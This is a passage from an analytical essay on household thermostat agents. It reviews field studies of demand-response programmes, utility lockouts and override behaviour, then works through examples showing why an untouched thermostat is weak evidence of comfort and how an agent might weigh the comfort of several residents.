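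The last of these is the most persuasive, because inertia can't explain why someone would choose a stronger setting. The override evidence is less direct. The climb before an override comes from the summer of 2018, before eco+ existed, and the 5% rate covers homes with and without the feature. Both findings show that people correct a temperature they dislike, but not how many people disliked what eco+ did and left it alone.

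The long period without opt-outs is also weaker evidence than it looks. Blonz and colleagues tracked the slider until late January 2020, but the cooling season ended around the beginning of October, so for most of those months there was no summer discomfort to react to.

A better test would be to randomize the slider's starting point. If households that began at 2 and households that began at 4 drifted towards the same average, the settings would reflect what people want, but if each group stayed near its starting point, they would mostly reflect ecobee's choice. Without such a test, the experiment is good evidence that most users found the feature tolerable, but not that 4 was the right starting point. Similarly, often-home households saved C$0.37 to C$0.57 per degree of discomfort, but this may differ from what they would have asked for in exchange.

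### The larger pilot

The Ontario homes were a small part of a much bigger rollout, which ecobee hired the consultancy Demand Side Analytics to evaluate. *Eco+ Thermostat Optimization Pilot* (2020) covers about 240,000 thermostats in the United States and Canada. Half of them, chosen at random, received the invitation.

The pilot also tested demand response, with 55 events in the summer of 2019 and 28 in 2020. On one typical event day in 2019, about 45% of the invited thermostats took part, although ecobee paid nobody for it. Participating thermostats cut demand by an average of 0.91 kW each in 2019 and 1.12 kW in 2020, with the largest cut in the first hour. This is strong evidence that a default can shift a lot of electricity use with very little effort from residents.

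The results for time-of-use prices are less certain. Few invited households turned that feature on, so Demand Side Analytics had to compare those that used it with similar households that didn't, and the two groups may differ in ways the matching missed. Users saved between 7% and 23% on cooling costs, depending on the tariff and the year. For customers of Hydro One, an Ontario utility, cooling during peak hours fell by 36% in 2019, far less than the 88% in the experiment by Blonz and colleagues.

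Part of the gap may come from how the experiment calculates the effect per user. Invited households that enrolled without the price feature still got other parts of eco+, such as faster detection of an empty house, and dividing by 0.24 counts any savings from those parts as savings from the price feature. Eco+ saved energy in both studies. But the summary of the larger one gives no results for comfort or overrides, so the evidence that people didn't mind comes mainly from Ontario.

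### When the dial stops working

The argument so far assumes that the override works. Xcel Energy, a utility, runs a voluntary programme called AC Rewards, which pays Colorado customers $100 for enrolling and $25 a year after that. In return, Xcel may adjust their thermostats on hot days. Customers can normally cancel an adjustment by changing the temperature.

Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Xcel locked about 22,000 customers out of their thermostats for hours on a Tuesday in August 2022, when temperatures were in the 90s (above 32 °C). Tony Talarico tried to turn up the cooling at his partner's home and found the thermostat fixed at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). Other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C).

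Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, told the station that an unexpected outage in Pueblo, hot weather and heavy air-conditioner use had caused the emergency. He said this was the first such lock in the programme's six years, and stressed that customers had chosen to join. Xcel did state on its website that rare system emergencies could trigger an event nobody could override, according to 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time*. Talarico said he had no idea this could happen.

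It happened again to at least one customer in August 2026. Kyri Baker wanted to set her thermostat to 75 °F (24 °C) so that her daughter could fall asleep, but could not get it below 79 °F. She told the television station KUSA that it was "kind of annoying" to help the grid and be penalized for it, as quoted in Big 97.9's *Woman Blocked From Lowering Temperature By Thermostat Due To Grid Stress* (2026). The radio station attributes the block to Saver's Switch, an older Xcel programme that turns air conditioners on and off remotely. KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) names AC Rewards, which seems more likely because that programme controls thermostat settings.

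Xcel's general defence of such controls, according to Big 97.9, is that they are a last resort before rotating power cuts. This is a serious argument, because a power cut would stop the air conditioning completely, including in homes that never joined any programme.

Still, a lock makes a difference only in homes where somebody would have overridden. If the 22,000 thermostats had each cut demand as much as those in the 2020 eco+ pilot, the total would have been about 25 MW. If one household in five would otherwise have overridden, the lock would have added about 5 MW of that, all of it from people who wanted their cooling back, including households with a sick relative or a child who couldn't sleep.

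Locks also tend to happen on the hottest days. An agent that relies on the override to protect heat-sensitive residents then loses that protection, because q falls to zero, when a mistake would do the most harm. The 2 °C default is again the better choice in that case. A utility that needs emergency control could offer it as a separate choice with a higher payment, so people with a reason to refuse can do so in advance.

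### Knowing there is something to override

Even when people can override a thermostat change, they may not know that one has happened. Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes an evaluation of AC Rewards by the consultancy Guidehouse. In the summer of 2020, Xcel called 15 events, each lasting four to six hours with a 4 °F setback. In surveys after three of them, only 44% of participants knew that an event had taken place. Of those who knew, 44% said they had opted out, which is about 20% of everyone surveyed.

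That 20% holds only if nobody who was unaware of the event opted out. It may be too low, since someone who feels hot can turn the thermostat down without knowing why the room is warm. But if being unaware does keep people from overriding, q could be well under the 0.84 required for a 4 °C default.

Participants were mostly content. About 90% said they were likely to stay in the programme, and only about 4% left each year. But several were confused about who was in charge of their thermostat, because they had both eco+ and AC Rewards and couldn't tell the two apart. One said, "I don't really know who's doing what to my thermostat anymore."

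Someone who doesn't know about an adjustment may mistake it for a fault. In a follow-up report, Denver7 spoke to Lisa Bledsoe, who paid $99 for a service call during the week of the 2022 lockout because her house had reached 80 °F (27 °C). The technician found nothing wrong. Bledsoe wasn't in AC Rewards but had joined Saver's Switch a decade earlier. Another customer, Thomas Nunley, said his thermostat was locked even though he had never signed up for AC Rewards.

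Romine agreed that Xcel should look for ways to communicate better. In April 2022, four months before the lockout, the company had responded to Guidehouse's findings by promising to develop pre-event notices. Yet in August 2026, the month Baker couldn't cool her home, an enrolment page for Xcel's programme still stated that customers could "opt out of any event, any time", without mentioning emergencies. Google, which enrols Nest thermostat owners in the same programme, told them they would "always remain in control".

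Advance notice also matters because a house takes time to cool. In Ontario, some discomfort lasted into the early evening, after the setpoints had returned to nearly normal. A parent who discovers at bedtime that the nursery is too warm can override the setting, but the room won't cool right away. A message at noon with a cancel button would let the parent act in time.

### Paying to override

In some programmes, overriding has consequences for the customer. Under Google's agreement for its Rush Hour Rewards programme in British Columbia, customers who override an event may not earn rewards. Xcel's programme for businesses lets customers cancel as many voluntary events as they need, but the company may remove customers with high opt-out rates, according to One-Stop Efficiency Shop's *Smart Thermostat Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2020).

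Utilities have a fair reason for such terms, because they are paying for lower demand and a customer who cancels every event provides none. The problem is that a customer can lose the whole payment by overriding once. Suppose a programme pays $25 a summer and withdraws all of it after the first override. For the heat-sensitive household in the worked example, cancelling a 4 °C rise cuts the loss from $3.40 to $0.10, a saving of $3.30. The household would need at least eight such afternoons for overriding to be worth losing the $25. With seven or fewer, it does better to put up with the heat, and the utility's records then show no objection.

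Paying for each event separately avoids this. If the same $25 covers 15 events, each override costs the household $1.67 and gains it $3.30, so the household overrides whenever it is too hot. The utility pays only for the events the household completes.

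## What it means when nobody overrides the thermostat

Agents that infer preferences treat an untouched thermostat as evidence that the temperature suits the household, while agents that act by default treat it as a reason to carry on. Both are often right, but people also leave a thermostat alone when they are out, when they haven't noticed the change, or when they are too hot but open a window to avoid an argument about the bill.

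### Five quiet afternoons

Take the hot afternoon again, with its 20% chance that someone at home is heat-sensitive. Suppose such a person overrides a 2 °C rise half the time. Other households override it 5% of the time, perhaps because someone has just come in from a run. The agent raises the setpoint by 2 °C on five afternoons, and nobody touches the thermostat. The probability of this is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, with a heat-sensitive person at home and 0.95⁵, or about 77%, without one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a heat-sensitive person lives there is now

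(0.2 × 0.5⁵) / (0.2 × 0.5⁵ + 0.8 × 0.95⁵) ≈ 1%

The agent moves to a 4 °C rise once the chance that the household isn't tolerant falls below about 4%, because that rise is then the best choice. This could happen after the third afternoon without an override, when the chance falls to 3.5%. If the household is tolerant, it gains another 12 cents an afternoon. If it isn't, it loses $3.40 instead of $0.40 on any afternoon when nobody overrides.

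This inference depends on the gap between the 50% and 5% override rates. If heat-sensitive people overrode no more often than anyone else, the chance would stay at 20% however many afternoons passed without an override. An overall override rate can't show how wide the gap is. In the example, households override on 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14% of afternoons. If everyone overrode on a random 14% of afternoons, whether they were hot or not, the overall rate would be the same, but an afternoon without an override would be no evidence of comfort.

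### How often people override

One of the larger field studies, *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021), found an override rate of 12.9%, close to that 14%. It covered 6,389 North American thermostats in the summer of 2019, and an average event started at about 3 p.m. and lasted three hours. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023) reports that users overrode 35% of events. Both studies used data that ecobee customers had agreed to share with researchers, so the brand of thermostat can't explain why one rate is nearly three times the other.

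Some of the variation between studies comes from what they count. In *Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events*, Tomat, Vellei and colleagues (2022) looked at 1,509 summer events on 990 ecobee thermostats. They counted both households that interrupted an event and households that had set a "hold" beforehand, a manual setting that suspends the normal schedule. Customers who hear about an event a day ahead can use a hold to prepare for it. A study that counts only interruptions would record no override for such a household, although it may have objected in advance. Tomat and colleagues also cite earlier work that found override rates of up to 39%.

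The events also differ in size and length. *Impact analysis of personalized thermostat demand response* describes programmes that raise cooling setpoints by 2 to 6 °F (1.1 to 3.3 °C) for hours. In a Massachusetts pilot that Kane and Sharma (2019) cite in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, up to 30% of participants overrode or opted out of an eight-hour event, compared with 10% for a three-hour one. Season may also matter. Participants in the pilot described in *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021) opted out of 13% of summer events and 6% of winter events. But in a simulation reported by IBPSA-USA, an association for building simulation, occupants overrode about 21% of winter events.

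Companies also influence the override rate by choosing which customers to keep. Bourg, Godinez and colleagues point out in *Beyond Automation* (2026) that utilities routinely remove customers who often opt out. The rate then looks reassuringly low only because the people who objected most are no longer in the data.

### Habit as well as heat

Sarran and colleagues used a decision tree, an algorithm that repeatedly splits cases into groups with different outcomes, to find what affected the override rate. The four main factors were how often the household normally changed its thermostat, the outdoor temperature, the length of the event, and the household's previous experience with demand response.

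*Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), a US national laboratory study of about 5,000 enrolled households with ecobee thermostats, identified indoor and outdoor temperature, housing type, past events and past overrides as predictors of overrides. Semi-detached houses generally had the highest override rates.

If people override because they are uncomfortable, temperature and event length should affect how often they do it, but habit matters too. Of two equally hot residents, the one who adjusts the thermostat every day will probably override, and the one who never touches it probably won't. An agent should therefore compare an afternoon without overrides with how often that household normally intervenes. Five untouched afternoons are worth noticing in a home where someone changes the setting daily, but they are hardly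 evidence at all in one where nobody has changed it since spring.

The 2023 study classifies users who rarely override the thermostat as "compliant" and those who often do as "non-compliant." This may help a utility predict how much electricity it can save. But an agent should not assume that compliant users are comfortable, because some may just be used to putting up with discomfort.

### Discomfort that builds up

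Length also matters because people can put up with a warm room for a while. Kane and Sharma measured how long residents took to correct a setting. Half of the 2 °F corrections came within about 30 minutes, and half of the 8 °F ones within about 15. These figures cover only corrections people made, so they don't show how many others stayed uncomfortable and did nothing.

Sharma (2025), in *Data–Driven Modeling of Dynamic Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior for Demand Response Applications*, turns the idea into a model called thermal frustration theory. Discomfort accumulates, and the person acts when it passes a threshold:

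Fₖ = (α × Fₖ₋₁ + β × (Tₖ − T꜀)) × mₖ

Fₖ is the frustration at time step k, Tₖ is the indoor temperature, and T꜀ is the temperature the person finds comfortable. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of earlier frustration that carries over, and β sets the weight of present discomfort. The last term, mₖ, is 1 if a sensor detects motion and 0 otherwise, so frustration drops to zero when the room seems empty.

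Suppose α is 0.9, β is 1, each step lasts five minutes and the person acts when F exceeds 15. The person then acts after 25 minutes in a room 4 °C too warm and after 70 minutes at 2 °C too warm, but never at 1 °C, because F levels off at 10. A one-hour event at 2 °C therefore passes without an override, although F ends at 14.4 and the person would have acted ten minutes later. An agent would be wrong to take this hour as approval and schedule three hours the next day.

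The simpler alternative is a comfort band model, in which people override the thermostat as soon as the temperature leaves a fixed range. Sharma fitted both models to each home and compared them on 634 thermostats with at least 25 manual changes each. One comparison excluded changes that looked like part of a daily routine, such as turning the temperature down at bedtime.

The frustration model then scored 49.4 and the comfort band 47.1 on a measure of how well a model ranks moments with an override above moments without one. Random guessing normally scores 50. On a second measure, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect prediction, the comfort band scored higher, at 0.11 against 0.096 for the frustration model. Neither model predicted overrides well, and Sharma accepts that the results can't establish which is better.

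The test scored each five-minute interval separately, so a model that predicted an override ten minutes early got no credit for being close. The idea that discomfort builds up remains plausible, but an agent couldn't yet rely on this model to tell a contented household from one that is close to overriding the thermostat.

The motion term is also a problem for the people who most need protection. According to a study that Kane and Sharma cite, when a person is present, infrared motion sensors of the kind in these thermostats detect them only 33% of the time. If someone is lying ill in bed, the model keeps resetting its estimate of their frustration to zero.

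### Cold rooms in Cordova

Researchers can also ask people how they feel while an event is happening. Nambiar, Schiavon and colleagues did this in Cordova, Alaska, for *Assessing Thermal Comfort and Participation in Residential Demand Flexibility Programs* (2025). Between November 2023 and April 2024, they scheduled 60 events in three homes with heat pumps, lowering the heating setpoint by 0.56 to 3.3 °C for one to three hours in the evening. They told residents to override the change whenever they needed to.

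The length of an event mattered more than the size of the setback. With a 1.1 °C setback, nobody took action during one-hour events, but people did in two-hour events and did so more often in three-hour ones. Raising the setback to 3.3 °C made little difference in two-hour events and clearly led to more action only in three-hour ones. This fits the idea that discomfort accumulates, although three homes are too few to test it well.

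Slow heat loss also helps explain why nobody overrides the thermostat. In the two-hour events without preheating that residents left alone, a 3.3 °C setback cooled the rooms by 1.1 °C at most. The families had accepted a room about one degree cooler, which isn't evidence that they would accept one three degrees cooler. Blonz and colleagues found a similar lag in Ontario, where setpoints rose much more than indoor temperatures did. An agent should record the temperature people experienced and treat the lack of an override as evidence about that temperature only.

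During events, adults in the three homes were texted a survey that took less than a minute. In about two thirds of the 30 responses, they wanted no change. In others, people said they would prefer to be warmer at a wide range of indoor temperatures, but they asked to adjust the thermostat only when the room was below 18.3 °C. Above that, people who wanted to be warmer chose to wait or do nothing.

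This is the most direct evidence that people can be uncomfortable without overriding the thermostat, and it comes from residents who knew about the events and had explicit permission to stop them. Some also lit a wood stove or switched on a space heater during three-hour events. Nambiar and colleagues counted this as a response to discomfort, but an agent that monitors only the thermostat would detect no objection. In summer, it would also miss a resident who turns on a fan or goes to sit in the basement.

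### Precooling and commands that never arrive

What happens before an event can change how people respond to it. In Cordova, people overrode the thermostat less often during longer events if the house had been preheated for an hour. Precooling should have the same effect in summer, and utility evaluations often claim that it does.

Bourg and colleagues found no support for this in California. They ran 54 events in 63 homes between 2023 and 2025 and, for one brand of thermostat, compared summer days with and without precooling. Opt-outs were slightly more common with precooling, and almost all of them came after it had ended, when the setpoint went up. Interviewees also said they were more sensitive to the temperature after precooling, and one described a "larger than typical temperature swing". Bourg and colleagues stress that the sample is small, and a slight difference could easily be chance.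 Still, if the swing bothers people, the lack of an override after an ordinary 2 °C rise is weak evidence that a household would accept the same rise after precooling.

Their records also show that on some afternoons when nobody overrode the thermostat, it had never carried out the command. A thermostat rejected the command if it was switched off or in the wrong mode, and one brand had a permanent hold that could block it. Other thermostats had lost their internet connection. The agent changed nothing in these homes, so the occupants had nothing to object to. An agent that logs "command sent, no override" without checking what the thermostat did would wrongly count the afternoon as acceptance.

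Frequent commands made matters worse. In the spring of 2025, the researchers sent a new command every hour to follow the price of electricity, and residents received up to seven notifications in a single event. No thermostat completed the full set of commands on any test day, which Bourg and colleagues attribute partly to residents tiring of the notifications. However, none of the interviewed users of the brand with the permanent hold reported seeing a notification on the thermostat or in its app.

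### Settings nobody revisits

A setting that stays the same for years looks like a stable preference. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How* (Méndez, Meier and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,263 ecobee thermostats in California with data from 2017 to 2025. The largest group of households, 63.4% of the sample, used only the three factory schedules (Home, Sleep and Away), with little difference in temperature between them.

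The settings in this group didn't drift from year to year, and they showed no detectable response to the pandemic in 2020, when many people were suddenly at home all day and might have wanted different temperatures. Méndez and colleagues conclude that these households probably set the thermostat when they installed it and never changed it again. The evidence is for the group as a whole, so some individual changes may have cancelled out. But if people can leave a setting unchanged through a lockdown, leaving it unchanged through a week of warm afternoons is poor evidence that they like it.

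Another 29.5% of households added their own schedules. Across the whole sample, people invented 514 schedule names, including "yoga", "movie time", "puppy" and "turtle". Homes were heated more during hours under a schedule named after a pet, even after accounting for other differences between the homes. A name like this is much better evidence of a preference than the absence of an override, because somebody chose it deliberately and it gives a reason for the setting.

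Another, more favourable explanation for silence is that people get used to the new temperature. *Energy Consumption and Habit Formation* (Ge and Ho, 2017) used data from over 60,000 smart thermostats and found that people's indoor temperature preferences adapt to the weather outside. A resident might dislike the first warm afternoon but not mind the tenth. An agent that sees only the thermostat's settings can't tell this resident from one who has given up complaining.

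### When people do override

An override is stronger evidence than the lack of one. In the example, a single override raises the chance that someone heat-sensitive is at home from 20% to 71%, above the roughly 62% at which the agent should leave the setpoint alone. But people override thermostats for many reasons, and some overrides stay in effect after the discomfort that prompted them has passed.

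*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments run with the Californian utility PG&E on 1,385 volunteer households. A randomly chosen group got a free smart thermostat. Engineering models predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. Over 18 months, the estimated effects were a 0.09% fall in electricity use and a 1.7% rise in gas use, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

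On average, the programmed schedules matched the US Department of Energy's advice, but residents overrode them nearly 1.7 times a day, typically with a less efficient setting. Brandon and colleagues found the predicted savings when they compared only the homes that chose efficient settings with the control group. They warn against reading this as cause and effect, since those households may have differed in other ways.

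Brandon and colleagues treat the overrides as users undoing the technology's benefits. For a household agent, they are also evidence that a schedule poorly records what people want once they are in the room. Someone who programs 78 °F for the afternoon may be stating a good intention rather than the temperature they will want. In many of these homes, overrides reflect the household's preferences better than the schedule does, so an agent that treated them as errors would misread what the household wants.

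It would also be wrong to assume that every override shows the temperature a person wants. Kane and Sharma found that more than half of manual changes replaced a setting the same user had entered earlier, which suggests that many people are still searching for a comfortable temperature. In the California study, people who opted out tended to overshoot, setting the thermostat about a degree beyond where it had been before the event.

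An override can also stay in place after the reason for it has passed. *The Impact of Climate Change* (Blair, Alizamir and Wang, 2026) finds, from detailed ecobee data, that households that frequently override their schedules stay at the new setting for long periods and only partly return to the old one. In an interview on ecobee's website, *How ecobee's Voluntary Donate Your Data Program is Playing a Role* (Gill and Arcilla, 2026), Blair describes someone who comes in on a hot day and uses the hold function to set the thermostat much lower, wrongly believing this will cool the house faster, and then forgets to turn it back up.

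An agent that counted each day of a forgotten hold as a new override would become far too confident. After three days, it would put the chance that a resident is heat-sensitive at 99.6%, when the single decision to set the hold justifies only 71%. The agent should count each decision once, however long the hold lasts.

Thermostat data show that a hold persisted, but not whether the resident forgot about it or liked the temperature. In an article by UVA Darden, his business school, Alizamir suggests that thermostats could remind people about a long hold or return to the schedule automatically. A reminder would save energy and also produce better evidence. If a resident reads it and keeps the hold, the agent has good reason to think they want that temperature.

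### When the person who minds can't act

The calculation that reached 1% assumed that a heat-sensitive person would override half the time. If that person can't reach the control, such as a toddler or a guest without the app, only the other residents can override. They do so 5% of the time whether or not someone heat-sensitive is home, so five afternoons without an override, or even fifty, should leave the chance that someone heat-sensitive is home at 20%. The agent should therefore keep to the 2 °C rise.

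Usually the agent won't know whether such a person could act. Let r be the share of heat-sensitive people who can't, and suppose the rest override half the time. The chance that someone heat-sensitive is at home then changes as follows:

| Quiet afternoons | r = 0 | r = 10% | r = 30% | r = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 5.5% | 9.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 7.6% | 20% |
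| 20 | under 0.1% | 2.4% | 7.0% | 20% |

With r at 30%, the chance never falls below 7%, so the agent should never move to 4 °C just because nobody has overridden the thermostat. The same is true whenever more than 16% of heat-sensitive people can't act, no matter how many afternoons pass without an override. More afternoons don't help because whatever kept the person from overriding on Monday, such as not having the app, probably still applies on Friday. The same calculation applies to people who can reach the thermostat but would never override it.

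The example also makes the agent's inference easier by allowing only two kinds of household. Suppose there is a third kind, with w at $0.10, that gains $0.40 from a 2 °C rise and loses $0.20 from a 4 °C rise. These residents have no reason to override at 2 °C, so their silence shows that they accept that rise, but not that they would accept a larger one. To go further, an agent could try 3 °C first and start counting again.

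### Asking during the event

Thermostat records don't show how much discomfort goes unreported, because a household that never overrides looks the same in them whether it is comfortable or not. To measure that discomfort, a company could text people during events on randomly chosen afternoons, in homes where nobody has overridden, and ask whether they are too warm, whether they know the setpoint has changed, and whether they could change it back. The survey would need to reach everyone at home who can answer, not only the account holder. Asking at the end of the summer is less reliable, since comfort changes during an event and, as Nambiar and colleagues note, people may not remember it accurately.

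Because the message itself would prompt some people to act, researchers could compare homes that receive it with similar homes that don't. If overrides jump in the first group, some of those residents had been uncomfortable without knowing there was anything to override. Randomly varying the size and length of the setback would show how quickly hidden discomfort grows. The researchers should also confirm that each thermostat carried out its command, ask residents about fans and heaters, and keep following customers who leave the programme or whom the utility removes.

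Such a survey would have to be much larger than the one in Cordova. If 5 out of 30 heat-sensitive people said they couldn't override, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%, so the survey couldn't show whether it is above or below 16%. A survey with 300 answers could do so if the true share were as low as 5% or as high as 30%.

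## People affected by the agent who do not control it

The person who installs a household agent usually chooses its goal, holds the password and receives its messages. Everyone else in the home lives with the same temperatures and noise. If they can't use the controls, their silence isn't evidence that they are comfortable, so the agent needs another way to take them into account.

### Who runs a shared home

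One person tends to manage a home's connected devices. *We Just Use What They Give Us* (Koshy, Park and colleagues, 2021) calls this person the pilot and the other users passengers. Its survey and interviews suggest that this arrangement is common and that a smart home comes to reflect its pilot's values, which makes the devices harder for passengers to fit into daily life. *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) found tensions when people chose and installed devices, during ordinary use, when something went wrong, and over the long term. According to a summary in *You, Me, and IoT* (Apthorpe, Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 2020), many of these tensions came from differences in power, technical skill and interest.

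Apthorpe and colleagues also surveyed 508 people in the United States who shared a home with connected devices. About 23% said the devices had caused disagreements, and 12% reported disputes over who should control a device. Nearly half (49%) said the devices had improved relationships. Only 13% of the sample had a smart thermostat, so the survey provides little evidence about heating in particular.

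One respondent's Nest thermostat switched to its energy-saving mode based on the location of his or her wife's phone. When she went out, the thermostat treated the house as empty, even though the respondent was still home. In another home, the husband installed smart bulbs and taped over the light switches. The young children then had to ask a voice assistant for light, and it sometimes failed to recognize what they said.

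A third respondent reported that the family had stopped arguing about the temperature because the thermostat now set it automatically. That may be a relief to the whole family, or the arguments may have ended because the schedule follows one person's preference. The survey had only one respondent per household, so it can't distinguish the two.

Software often makes it hard to share control. *KRATOS* (2019) notes that most smart-home platforms of the time gave a user either full control or none. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) gives the example of roommates who set the temperature through an app that the others don't use. The problem remained in 2026, when *Control in Context* quoted an owner who said their wife couldn't change a routine if the owner added it in one app.

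Giving every resident access is a simple remedy, but it may not be enough. *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019) explored detailed access controls for shared homes. Residents wanted such controls for some purposes, but trust, respect and convenience made them less inclined to use them. A family that gets along is unlikely to assign detailed permissions, so an agent can't rely on the settings to learn whose comfort matters.

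### Two weeks of thermostat diaries

For *Thermostat wars?*, Sintov, White and Walpole (2019) recruited people door to door in Columbus, Ohio, in autumn 2017. Every night for two weeks, they asked 112 participants, each from a different shared household, whether anyone had adjusted the thermostat that day and what the household had discussed about the temperature.

Women reported being too hot or too cold on an average of 0.77 days, and men on 0.21. In the diaries, participants reported discomfort somewhere in the household on 250 days, but said they were uncomfortable themselves on only 57 of them. An agent that asked one person per home whether they were comfortable could therefore have missed most of the discomfort.

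Sintov and colleagues sorted the conversations by how they began and ended. In 55 cases people agreed throughout, in 58 they disagreed at first but compromised, and in 31 they still disagreed at the end. On days with an agreement or a compromise, the odds that someone adjusted the thermostat were more than twice as high as on other days, after allowing for whether anyone was uncomfortable. On days with an unresolved conflict, the odds were about a quarter as high.

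This is partly true by definition, since people who can't agree on a change often won't make one. Still, an agent that learns from thermostat adjustments should not assume that an unchanged setting suits everyone, because someone may have asked for a change and been overruled.

Women were less likely than men to report agreements and compromises, and slightly more likely to report conflicts. This may be because partners give in to men more often, but the diaries can't establish that. Only one person in each household kept a diary, and a man and a woman might describe the same conversation differently. The diaries also recorded only 31 conflicts, and the sample was unusually educated (93% had a university degree). The finding that women are uncomfortable more often is better supported, because earlier studies found the same.

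### Who pays when peak power costs more

White and Sintov's *Health and financial impacts of demand-side response measures differ across sociodemographic groups* analysed a summer trial in the hot southwestern United States. A utility randomly assigned volunteers to one of two time-of-use tariffs or to their existing flat rate, and the analysis covered 7,487 households.

Bills rose for everyone on the new time-of-use rates, but they rose more in households with older or disabled people. These households were less likely than others to reduce their electricity use at peak times or cut back on air conditioning, according to Ohio State University's *Demand-based billing disproportionately increases costs, compromises health for some users*. Disabled people and Hispanic households on these rates also more often reported seeking medical attention because of the heat.

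Other groups that the study classed as vulnerable did better in some respects. Low-income and Hispanic households had smaller bill increases than their counterparts, and households with young children had better health outcomes. But low-income residents reported more discomfort, according to Scientific American's *Switching to Renewables Can Hurt Vulnerable Groups*.

Random assignment makes it likely that the tariffs caused the overall differences. But White and Sintov compared six groups on several outcomes, so one or two of the results could be due to chance. Sintov also told the magazine that this was one pilot in one place during one season. The finding about older and disabled people's bills is the most believable, because someone who runs medical equipment or tolerates only a narrow range of temperatures can't easily put off using electricity until 8 p.m.

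The trial tested prices rather than automation, but its results raise a concern about household agents. The older households mostly kept their cooling on at peak times and paid for it. An agent told to cut the bill would save the most by reducing that cooling. A high peak-time bill may reflect waste, but it may also be the only sign in the data that someone in the home needs the cooling.

### Children, tenants and guests

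Evidence on children is thin. The better health outcomes in homes with young children may mean that parents watched the children closely, but the trial can't establish the cause. Families with children seem to have less room to adjust. *Enhancing Participation in Residential Demand Response* (Nambiar, Rosenberg and colleagues) cites an earlier field study in which households without dependents or pets were more flexible.

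The same paper reports a trial in five rented apartments in a senior housing centre in Stockton, California, where ceiling fans supplemented the air conditioning. The researchers ran demand-response events there between August and October 2023. About 95% of survey responses asked for no change in temperature. The requests for cooler air all came from one participant, whose home had a large, single-pane, west-facing window. Indoor temperatures during the events changed no more in that apartment than in the others.

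An average across the building would have hidden this person. A tenant can't replace the window, and Scientific American points out that many landlords have little incentive to pay for insulation or efficient appliances because they don't benefit directly. If the landlord also holds the agent's account and pays for the power, the agent takes instructions from someone who saves $1.40 on the hot afternoon but doesn't feel the heat.

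Research on guests has mostly concerned cameras and privacy, so there is little evidence about thermostats beyond cases like the pregnant daughter and her parents' Nest. Some smart locks offer guest access that expires after a set time. A thermostat could offer visitors the same access, which would at least give them a way to object.

### Four rules for one thermostat

Suppose three people are at home on the hot afternoon. The account holder and a second resident tolerate heat well, with w at $0.04, and the third is heat-sensitive, with w at $0.30. This time the agent knows everyone's preferences, but it still has to decide whose to follow.

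| Rise in setpoint | Saving on the bill | Discomfort of each tolerant resident | Discomfort of the heat-sensitive resident | Total for the household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 °C | $0.80 | $0.16 | $1.20 | −$0.72 |
| 4 °C | $1.40 | $0.64 | $4.80 | −$4.68 |

The simplest rule is to obey the account holder. If she considers only the saving and her own comfort, 4 °C is worth $0.76 to her and 2 °C is worth $0.64, so the agent chooses 4 °C. Most products work roughly this way, and the advantage is that everybody knows who is responsible.

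A majority vote gives the same result. If the saving goes into a shared budget, the second tolerant resident has the same reason as the account holder to choose 4 °C, which wins by two votes to one. A vote to gain 12 cents over the milder option has the same weight as a vote to avoid losing an extra $3.60.

The outcome also depends on who receives the money. If the three split the saving equally, each tolerant resident gets 47 cents from a 4 °C rise but suffers discomfort worth 64 cents. Both then prefer a 2 °C rise, which leaves each of them 11 cents ahead, and they still outvote the heat-sensitive resident.

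Adding up everyone's costs gives 0 °C, because either rise would cause more harm than it saves. This rule accounts for how strongly people feel, which seems right for a shared room. But when power is expensive enough, it can still put savings ahead of the heat-sensitive resident's comfort. If prices double, a 2 °C rise saves $1.60 and causes total discomfort valued at $1.52, so the agent warms the house. The heat-sensitive resident bears $1.20 of that discomfort, and the rule doesn't ensure that anyone compensates them.

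Under the fourth rule, some needs work as vetoes. If the heat-sensitive resident can't safely tolerate a rise in temperature, the agent doesn't consider one, whatever the price. Vetoes work only if they are rare, because an agent that had to respect every dislike could hardly change anything. They therefore suit medical limits on temperature better than ordinary taste.

In most homes, adding up costs within a few such limits seems the best of these approaches. It protects people from serious harm without treating every preference as a limit. But it requires the agent to compare people's discomfort in dollars, and a person with less money may put a lower dollar value on the same discomfort.

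### Cooling one room

So far the agent has chosen among three settings for the whole house. Suppose it can also keep the heat-sensitive resident's room at the usual temperature for $0.20, with a window unit or a separate heating and cooling zone, and raise the rest of the house by 2 °C. The household total is then

$0.80 − $0.20 − 2 × $0.16 = +$0.28

This is better than any of the whole-house settings. The agent gained more by finding another option than it could have by switching voting rules.

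The choice of rule still matters with the new option. The option is worth $0.44 to the account holder, but she would still get $0.76 from a 4 °C rise, and a majority would still vote for 4 °C. Much less money is at stake, though, because sparing the heat-sensitive resident entirely now costs the account holder $0.32 instead of $0.76.

The calculation also assumes that the heat-sensitive resident spends the afternoon in that room. A grandmother might rather sit in the kitchen with everyone else than stay in the only cool bedroom. If she would pay more than 28 cents to avoid staying there, the plan is worse than leaving the whole house alone. The agent should ask her as well as the account holder.

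### Writing other people into the objective

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, in *Be Considerate* (2021), build concern for others into reinforcement learning. Their agent's reward includes the future rewards that other people and agents in its environment can expect. In simplified form,

considerate reward = α₁ × task reward + α₂ × Σⱼ Vⱼ(s)

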